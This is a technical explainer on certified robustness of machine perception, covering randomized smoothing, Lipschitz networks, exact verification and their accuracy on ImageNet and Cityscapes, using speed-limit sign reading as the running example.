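# Certified robustness of machine perception under natural distribution shift and adversarial attack

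## What would perception have to guarantee?

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A camera supplies a grid of numbers, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) supplies a cloud of points, and a model, almost always a deep neural network, converts them into output that a driver or another program can use. This output may be one label for a whole image (classification), boxes around the objects in it (detection), a label for every pixel (segmentation) or a distance to each surface (depth estimation). Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that such outputs remain correct when the input changes. Most of its theory concerns classification, where an answer is either right or wrong.

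A camera that reads speed-limit signs is a convenient example, partly because a legal target for it already exists. Every new car, van, lorry and bus in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance since 7 July 2024, according to the memorandum to the technical rules (European Commission, 2021). This system works out the current limit and warns the driver or slows the vehicle. The rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021), require it to determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance of a test drive, and over at least 80% on each of three types of road. But the requirement applies only to signs that are not significantly faded, bent or vandalised, and not covered by leaves, snow or dirt. There must also be no blinding sun, and no fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility. The regulation sets no numerical target outside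 those conditions. Its preamble describes the system as a "best-effort" aid and leaves the driver responsible throughout.

Even within the conditions, a percentage score depends on what is counted. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, scored how well three cars identified speed limits on real roads, both by distance and at the points where the limit changed. According to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*, the worst car scored 91% by distance and 74% at the changes, and the best scored 98% and 90%. A long stretch under one limit adds a lot to the distance score but requires little sign reading. Errors matter more when software also controls the speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the group found the system frequently exceeded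 limits.

### Attacks and shifts

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model err. For the sign reader, it might be a faint pattern, invisible to the driver, that makes it read a 50 as an 80. Such patterns are easy to find. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that one exists for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, although it takes a lot of random noise to fool the same network. They explain this by the way a classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label. From a typical image, the nearest border is far away in most directions but very close in a few, and an attacker searches for those few.

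Distribution shift, which can occur without an attacker, is a difference between the training data and the data in use in how likely images and their correct labels are to occur together. Fog, a new camera or a foreign typeface changes the images but not their meanings. A move from motorways to housing estates changes how often each speed limit occurs. A legal reform could change the correct label for an image that looks the same as before. These shifts call for different remedies, and the last is especially difficult because it can't be detected from the images alone.

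### Measuring a change

To prove anything about "small" changes one needs a measure of size. Treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a perturbation $\delta$ as a list of $d$ amounts to add to them. Two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. It adds up change across the whole image, so an attacker limited by it can change a few pixels a lot or all of them a little. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited by it can change every pixel, but only slightly.

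A threat model is the set of changes we assume an attacker can make. Usually it is a ball, $\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|\le r\}$, in one of these norms. Balls are mathematically convenient and capture the worrying case of a change nobody can see, but they poorly describe the changes that happen on a street. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, calls such threat models narrow and artificial, and points to rain, fog and man-made alterations to the scene as the disturbances that occur in practice.

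### Tests and proofs

Empirical robustness is measured by attacking a model and counting the inputs it still gets right. This tends to overestimate robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one tested failed. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs perturbed to raise its error, has the same problem. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training can only approximate the worst perturbation of each example, so the loss it minimises is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Many defences of this general kind looked strong until researchers developed better attacks.

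A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's output on a given input. If that set is a ball of radius $R$ around an image $x$, the certificate proves that $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ whenever $\|\delta\|\le R$, and $R is called the certified radius of $x$. Some methods get $R$ from a vote over noisy copies of the image, others from a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Most methods are conservative and may fail to certify a stable prediction. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. For a given threat model, the model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack.

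Certified accuracy is really a curve, since it falls as the radius grows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. At radius 1 they certified 37%, and at radius 3 only 12%. (These are early results, useful here for the shape of the curve.)

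Researchers often summarize the curve with the average certified radius, which is the mean of $R$ over the test set with wrongly classified images counted as zero. This average can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier which always returns the same label can reach an arbitrarily large average, given enough computation for the certificates. In one of their examples, the inputs are split evenly between two classes. With 50 noisy copies of each input, a constant classifier, which is wrong on half the inputs, gets an average radius of 0.565, while a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input gets 0.544. With 100 copies the second classifier scores higher, and with 200 the constant classifier does again.

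The metric also gives too much weight to gains on easy images. With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of correct votes on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it from zero to 76% on a hard one. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from leading conferences that claimed the best results with customised models, and seven based that claim on the average radius alone. A sign reader tuned to increase the average radius could become extremely stable on clean motorway signs but fail on faded ones.

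### Stable does not mean correct

Computing a certificate does not involve the true label. If the camera reads a 50 as an 80 by a wide margin, the wrong reading gets a large certified radius, and the proof is still valid. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong model guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which no current method has.

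A prediction can be certified as robust and still be wrong. This is easy to miss on a test set, because the images are labeled and certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. A car on the road has no labels to check against. It could compute a certified radius for each prediction as it drives, and a large radius would show that no small attack could change that prediction. But fog might already have made the prediction wrong.

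### The joint goal

So a useful guarantee has to cover the conditions in which images arise as well as small changes to each image. Write $P$ for the distribution of the training data. Around it, put an ambiguity set $\mathcal U(P)$, a set of possible deployment distributions over which the guarantee is meant to hold. The joint goal is a lower bound $a$ on accuracy, high enough to be useful, such that

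$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal U(P)}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \delta\in\Delta\,\big]\ \ge\ a .$$

The model must be right with probability at least $a$ when an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is drawn from the worst deployment distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set and an attacker then makes the worst allowed change to $x$. This reduces to ordinary robustness to attack when the ambiguity set contains only $P$, and to ordinary robustness to shift when the threat model allows no change.

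The formula combines two kinds of claim. The part inside the brackets is about one image, and a certificate can prove mathematically that it holds whatever the attacker does. The probability outside the brackets covers images nobody has seen yet, so it can only be estimated statistically.

Without a shift, it is easy to generalize from a test sample to the whole population. Suppose engineers test $n$ images drawn independently from $P$ and certify a share $\hat c$ of them as correct and stable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, the share in the whole population is at least $\hat c-\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$ with confidence $1-\beta$. For 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, the subtracted term is under two percentage points.

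That bound holds only for $P$. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies when a model may answer and when it should abstain, states the same restriction for all its formal guarantees and tests what happens when the distribution changes. On a benchmark of user requests, raising the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30% reduced precision under the old policy to 0.753. Exact reweighting for the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, reweighting by the inputs could not correct for the shift.

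Extending a guarantee from one distribution to another requires an assumption about how the two are related. In a simple example, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) bounds the failure rate under an unknown distribution of perturbations by a constant times the rate under a known one, plus a remainder. If the constant is 10, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% under the unknown distribution requires a rate below 0.1% under the known one.

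*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an assumption that is more natural for images. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ that can be produced from $P$ by moving each image a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ (the local budget) and then replacing at most a fraction $\rho$ of the images with arbitrary ones (the global budget).

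*When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the set to conformal prediction, a method that outputs enough candidate labels to include the right one with a chosen probability. The local budget loosens the cut-off for admitting a label, and the global budget $\rho$ adds to the target probability, so a 90% target with $\rho=0.05$ needs a 95% cut-off. Once $\rho$ passes 0.1, the method can guarantee 90% only by admitting every label.

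With this ambiguity set, an ordinary certificate is enough in theory to guarantee accuracy under shift and attack together. Suppose each image keeps its correct label when it shifts, and let $c$ be the certified accuracy on $P$ at radius $r+\varepsilon$. If the weather moves a certified image by at most $\varepsilon$ and an attacker then adds a perturbation of at most $r$, the result is still inside the certified ball, so the prediction is still correct. At most a fraction $\rho$ of images move farther than $\varepsilon$, so accuracy under attack is at least $c-\rho$ for every distribution in the set. The difficulty is how large $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ must be to cover real conditions.

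### How far away is the weather?

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If values run from 0 to 1, a change at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Brightening every value by 0.1, as a break in the clouds might, has an $\ell_2$ size of about 39.

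| Change to the image | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_\infty$ size |
|---|---|---|
| One value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value by 0.0026 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| Every value by one grey level | 1.5 | 0.0039 |
| Every value by 0.1 | 39 | 0.1 |
| 500 pixels from white to black | 39 | 1 |

Fog changes an image by at least as much. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel value with a uniform grey. If the fog replaces 30% of the light, and the scene differs from that grey by about 0.4 per value, each value moves by about 0.12 and the whole image by about 47 in Euclidean distance, compared with a largest radius of 3 in the 2019 ImageNet figures above.

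So ordinary weather lies far outside the certified ball. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 39 would require certificates at a radius of at least 39. Keeping $\varepsilon$ small and counting the foggy images in $\rho$ works if fog is rare, but on a foggy day $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound $c-\rho$ is worthless. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a different bound, which limits the average movement of the images instead of the largest, but it has the same problem if movement is measured in pixels. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, an average shift of 0.5 lowers guaranteed accuracy by up to 38 points, and a shift of 39 reduces it to zero. The paper notes that visible colour changes have a very large $\ell_2$ norm, and measures them by the settings of the colour transformation instead.

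A bigger ball would not solve the problem either, because an $\ell_2$ ball large enough to include the brightening can also include a sign with a different speed limit. The change in the last row of the table has the same $\ell_2$ size as the brightening, and its 500 pixels are 1% of the image, roughly what it takes to paint the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 on a moderately large sign. Two images that far apart with different correct labels cannot both have a certified radius above about 19, because their balls would overlap and the model would have to assign two labels to the same image.

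## How is a prediction certified, and how accurate are certified models?

Most certificates that researchers can compute for photographs today have $\ell_2$ radii between 0.1 and 3, but ordinary weather would require 39 or more. Much of this limit comes from the methods used to compute them. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change, and verification programs analyze the network's arithmetic directly. Smoothing gives the highest certified accuracy on large photographs, but each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network.

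### A vote over noisy copies

Start with any classifier $f$, which we call the base classifier. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Write $p_A$ for the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that $g$ returns the same label for every image within a distance

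$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.999 becomes 3.09.

This holds because the noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

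The exact limit comes from assuming the worst about $f$. All we know is that the region where $f$ answers $A$ holds a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The region that loses votes fastest has a flat border at right angles to $\delta$, with the cloud moving straight towards it. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) The border starts $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack brings it $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ closer. So after the attack, $A$ still has a share of at least

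$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big).$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability is at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. Label $A$ remains the prediction as long as the lower bound on its probability is larger than this upper bound, and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the radius $R$.

Suppose the speed-limit camera uses noise with $\sigma=0.5$, and at least 90% of the noisy copies come out as a 50. All other labels together then have at most 10%, so $p_B\le 0.1$, and

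$$R\ \ge\ \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64.$$

Most implementations bound $p_B$ by $1-p_A$ in this way, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Nothing in the argument depends on the inside of $f$, which can be a network of any size or design. The certificate does apply only to $g$, though. A car that relied on it would have to take the vote on the road as well, and not just in the laboratory. (It could use a smaller vote for the prediction alone, and abstain when the result was too close.)

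### What the samples cost

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so in practice we estimate it:

1. Run $f$ on a few noisy copies, commonly 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate $A$.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ fresh copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count the votes for $A$.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for yes-or-no counts. Abstain if the bound is 0.5 or less.
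4. Put the bound into the radius formula.

The confidence bound has a failure probability $\alpha$, usually 0.001, which is the largest chance that the certificate for a given image overstates its radius. If the model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 copies as the 50, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.890 and the radius drops from 0.64 to 0.61. If it classifies 90 of 100 copies as the 50, the bound is only about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38.

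Sampling also puts a cap on the radius. Even if every copy votes the same way, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is always less than 1. With $\alpha=0.001$ this gives:

| Noisy copies | Bound on $p_A$ if all agree | Largest possible radius | The same with $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\,\sigma$ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\,\sigma$ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\,\sigma$ | 1.60 |
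| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\,\sigma$ | 1.91 |

Ten times as many copies buys very little extra radius. A much larger radius has to come from more noise, and more noise makes the image harder to recognise. To certify the brightening of size 39 with 10,000 copies, $\sigma$ would have to be about 12, or twelve times the whole range from black to white. (Smoothing has further limits in high dimension, especially for $\ell_\infty$ balls.)

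Each noise level suits some radii and not others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for the same ImageNet classifier at two noise levels. With $\sigma=0.5$, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2, which is above the cap on the certifiable radius at that noise level. With $\sigma=1$, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.

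To fix this, they choose the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each image. If this is done carelessly, an attacker could change the noise level along with the image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee that, they use a second smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ and certify its choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

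On ImageNet, the resulting system reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2, with 10,000 samples and a total failure probability of 0.001. It beats an earlier method with adjustable noise at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. It doesn't beat a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 at radii 0.5 and 1, or a fixed $\sigma$ of 1 at radius 2, but it gives reasonable results at all of these radii with a single system.

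Standard smoothing is also slow. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on a data-centre graphics processor, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, a compact network took 691 seconds to certify one 32-by-32-pixel image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

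Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that smoothing requires prohibitive computation, and that even a failure probability below 0.1% makes it unsuitable where security is critical. The second objection seems weaker to me than the first, because reducing the failure probability takes little extra computation.

A camera that certifies 30 frames a second at $\alpha=0.001$ could issue an invalid certificate about every 33 seconds. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-9}$ reduces this to about one a year, and keeping the same maximum certified radius requires only three times as many noisy copies of each image. The time per image is much harder to reduce than the rate of invalid certificates.

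### Denoising before the vote

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one performs very poorly on noisy images, so its radius is zero for almost all inputs. The original solution was to train the classifier on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. The denoiser and classifier together count as a base classifier, so the proof needs no change.

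Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took the denoiser from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. For each vote, their method does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Find the step $t$ of the diffusion process with the same amount of noise, by solving $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. Here $\alpha_t$ is a constant of the diffusion model that shrinks as the noise grows, and has nothing to do with the failure probability.
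3. Multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which puts it on the scale the diffusion model expects.
4. Apply the denoiser once and classify the result.

Image generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gives higher accuracy here. Their explanation is that the denoiser already has all the available information at the first step, and each further step adds a little fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. A single step also takes hundreds of times less computation.

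A method that uses publicly available models without retraining certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, and 54.3% at radius 1. It used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Its advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3 it certified 13.1% of the images, fewer than several older methods did.

Denoising introduces a distribution shift of its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show where it comes from. Write the added noise as $\sigma\epsilon$ and the denoiser's estimate of it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$. The denoised image is then

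$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

Any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by $\sigma$. The classifier, which was trained on clean photographs, therefore receives slightly wrong ones. A denoiser might turn a very noisy 50 into a crisp 80. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew steadily with $\sigma$, both in pixel values and on a measure of perceived similarity.

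This shift doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the vote counts the labels the classifier actually outputs. It does reduce the number of correct votes, which lowers the radius and accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had already lessened this effect by training the classifier further on denoised images with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues adjust the noise $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's error, to find the noise that harms classification most, and train on the result.

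In the ImageNet comparison, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% with no further training, 68% with random noise and 74% with the worst-case noise. At radius 1, the figures were 54%, 59% and 64%. Each certificate used 10,000 copies and allowed a failure probability of 0.001.

Those percentages come from 100 images. By the Hoeffding bound, 74 successes in 100 imply a population success rate of at least 55% with 99.9% confidence, whereas 711 in 1,000 imply at least 65%. These results therefore don't establish that the 2025 method beats the 2022 result. The improvement over the baselines in the same experiment is more convincing, partly because it also appeared on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 42.8% with random noise to 46.6%. At radius 0.25, however, an older method with no denoiser still did better, with 74.9% against 69.6%.

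### A shortcut that gives up the proof

Because the vote is slow, Lin and colleagues propose predicting its outcome without taking it. They state that their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, preserves formal guarantees. It cut the time for an ImageNet certificate from 123.5 seconds to 10.8.

The method runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how its internal features would respond to a tiny change. It then assumes that they respond to the noise in the same proportion, which makes the scores approximately Gaussian. It replaces the distribution over labels with a Dirichlet distribution, a convenient formula for random sets of probabilities. It then samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the top label has the highest probability, and applies the usual confidence bound.

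The confidence bound therefore covers the error from sampling the formula, but not the difference between the formula and the real network. The paper proves a theorem about part of that difference, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution. But the theorem holds when the scores vary little and contains a constant that the method does not calculate, and the method subtracts nothing from $p_A$ to allow for the error. No theorem covers the first step, which assumes small noise, although noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical length of about 194.

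With $\sigma=0.5$, ordinary voting on networks trained without noise classified 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly. The reported certified accuracy of Laplace-bridged smoothing on such a network was 67.0% at radius zero and 46.5% at radius 1. Valid certified accuracy for the vote can't exceed the vote's accuracy. The 67.0% looks much more like the network's accuracy on clean images, and the smoothing theorem doesn't apply to that accuracy.

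This is a fast approximation of a certificate. It may help in choosing which images to put through a full vote, but its figures aren't comparable with those of methods that have a proof. A sounder way to save time is to use each sample more efficiently. In the same comparison, a method that counts real votes but uses tighter confidence calculations took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, with almost the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing.

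### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A classifier normally produces a score for each label and picks the highest. Suppose we know its Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its scores can change per unit of change in the image. Then the gap between the two highest scores, called the margin, gives a certificate directly:

$$R=\frac{F_A(x)-F_B(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ appears because an attack can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the list of scores moves a distance $s$, the margin shrinks most when the winning score falls by $s/\sqrt2$ and the runner-up rises by $s/\sqrt2$, a total of $\sqrt2\,s$. If the 50 scores 1.0, the 80 scores 0.3 and $L=1$, the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt2$, or about 0.49. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, and the certificate has no failure probability.

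A useful $L$ is hard to find. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but that product can be enormous. If each of fifty layers amplifies changes by a factor of up to 1.5, the product is over 600 million, and dividing by it makes the radius too small to be useful. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it is generally intractable.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 to the image was enough to eliminate that margin. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

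The usual solution is to build the network only from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of the constants is also at most 1. Common activation functions meet this condition, and so does a linear layer if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, because a layer that shrank vectors would also meet the condition but would shrink the margins too.

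Ordinary training steps do not keep a weight matrix orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal. Others calculate an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, makes each training step a small rotation of the existing matrix, which keeps it orthogonal. For speed, it approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

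Image networks also combine information from neighbouring pixels, normally with convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving some of its channels by one position in each direction between the rotations.

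These restrictions exclude transformers, the most successful design in current AI. Transformers rely on attention, which computes how much weight each part of the input gives to every other part. Brau and colleagues explain that these weights come from products of the input with itself, so their rate of change grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. Standard attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for real images, but it is useful only if it is small. Researchers have designed modified versions of attention with a bound. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

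Smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the network as a black box. The two approaches are closely related, though. Brau and colleagues show that the smoothed probability of any label, after conversion by $\Phi^{-1}$, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ whatever the base network. The noise therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal matrices do in LipNeXt.

A certificate's correctness also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that a team formally verifying one certifier found exploitable errors in the reference code of an established Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, that code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. One common weakness is estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant with a procedure that approaches it from below. If the procedure stops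 early, $L$ is too small and the certified radius is too large.

Rounding also affects certified radii. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the precision of the whole calculation. As a hypothetical example, if each of 32 layers lengthened vectors by 1% more than assumed, the radii would be 37% too large. Engineers therefore have to check numerical precision for "deterministic" certificates too.

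### Exact verification and looser bounds

Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates are conservative, but a program can in principle determine exactly whether any perturbation in the ball changes the label. Most networks combine linear layers with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A program can write these operations and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints, then search for a solution in which a wrong label scores highest. Any such solution is an attack, and a proof that none exists shows that the prediction is robust.

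Exact verification is hard because each unit can be either on or off. A network with 100 undecided units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations, and a large image network has millions of units. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Practical verifiers therefore solve an easier problem. They compute a set of outputs guaranteed to contain every output an attacker could reach, and usually some that no attacker could. If the correct label scores highest for every output in the set, the prediction is certified. If not, the verifier returns "unknown".

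The simplest version, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and a network calculates $x-x$. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it does not account for both terms being the same number. Such errors build up over many layers. Tighter relaxations preserve more of the relationships between values but take longer to compute. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that the segmentation networks in verification competitions have fewer than a million parameters.

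### Accuracy on ImageNet

These are the main results for classifiers with a proof:

| Method | $\ell_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noisy copies per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for a small radius | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | none |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | none |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 10,000 |
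| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 1 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 |
| The same with worst-case noise training, 2025 | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | 10,000 |
| The same with worst-case noise training, 2025 | 1 | 79% | 64% | 10,000 |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | 0.5 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 10,000 |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% | 10,000 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius, so the two LipNeXt rows describe different models, each with about two billion parameters. The model for the larger radius has clean accuracy 16 points lower. The 2022 denoising rows also use the best noise level for each radius, so a deployed system, which would have to use one setting, could not achieve both results.

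At radius 1, the only radius in the table that both approaches share, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy. LipNeXt's 22.4% is below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019. Smoothing leads partly because denoised smoothing can use transformers pretrained on much larger image collections, whereas LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. However, LipNeXt certifies a prediction in one run of the network, and its certificate has no failure probability.

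Lipschitz networks are still improving. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best Lipschitz network before LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1. LipNeXt's lead is much narrower at the small radius, where a network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7%. That network used artificially generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

Certified accuracy rises slowly with model size and with the amount of training data. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide, and so roughly sixteen times as large, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

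ImageNet is a hard test, partly because its classes include many similar breeds of dog. A model that reads speed-limit signs has far fewer classes to distinguish, so it might do considerably better. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images had 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Its certified accuracy fell to 55.8% when the radius tripled.

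All of these tests used images from the same source as the training data, with no change of weather, place or camera.

### Segmentation and detection

Vehicles and medical systems often need more than one label per image. Segmenting a 1024-by-1024 image requires over a million labels, one for each pixel. Smoothing takes a separate vote for each pixel, so the confidence bounds must allow for a million chances of error. The method Massena and colleagues use for comparison corrects for this statistically and abstains on pixels where the vote is too close.

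Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz network for segmentation instead. They first calculate a radius for every pixel from its margin. It would be too pessimistic to assume that one attack can flip every pixel whose radius is below the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, because the Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all scores across the image. An attack that flips a set of pixels with radii $R_1,R_2,\dots$ must satisfy

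$$R_1^2+R_2^2+\dots\ \le\ \varepsilon^2.$$

To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up their squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the total reaches the square of the attacker's budget. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could flip at most 100 of them, since $(0.1/0.01)^2=100$.

They tested the network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. At $\ell_2$ radius 0.1 it guaranteed 81.8% pixel accuracy on average, and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing guaranteed 83.1% with 80 noisy copies, but needed about 62 seconds. At radius 0.17 the gap widened, to 77.3% for the Lipschitz network and 84.8% for smoothing with 120 copies. (The smoothing results come from 100 images, with a failure probability of 0.001.)

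Certified segmentation can already run at close to the speed a vehicle needs, with seemingly respectable accuracy, but the certified radius of 0.1 is tiny. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over a colour image of that size moves each value by about a seventieth of one grey level, while the same change concentrated on a single value moves it by a tenth of the range from black to white.

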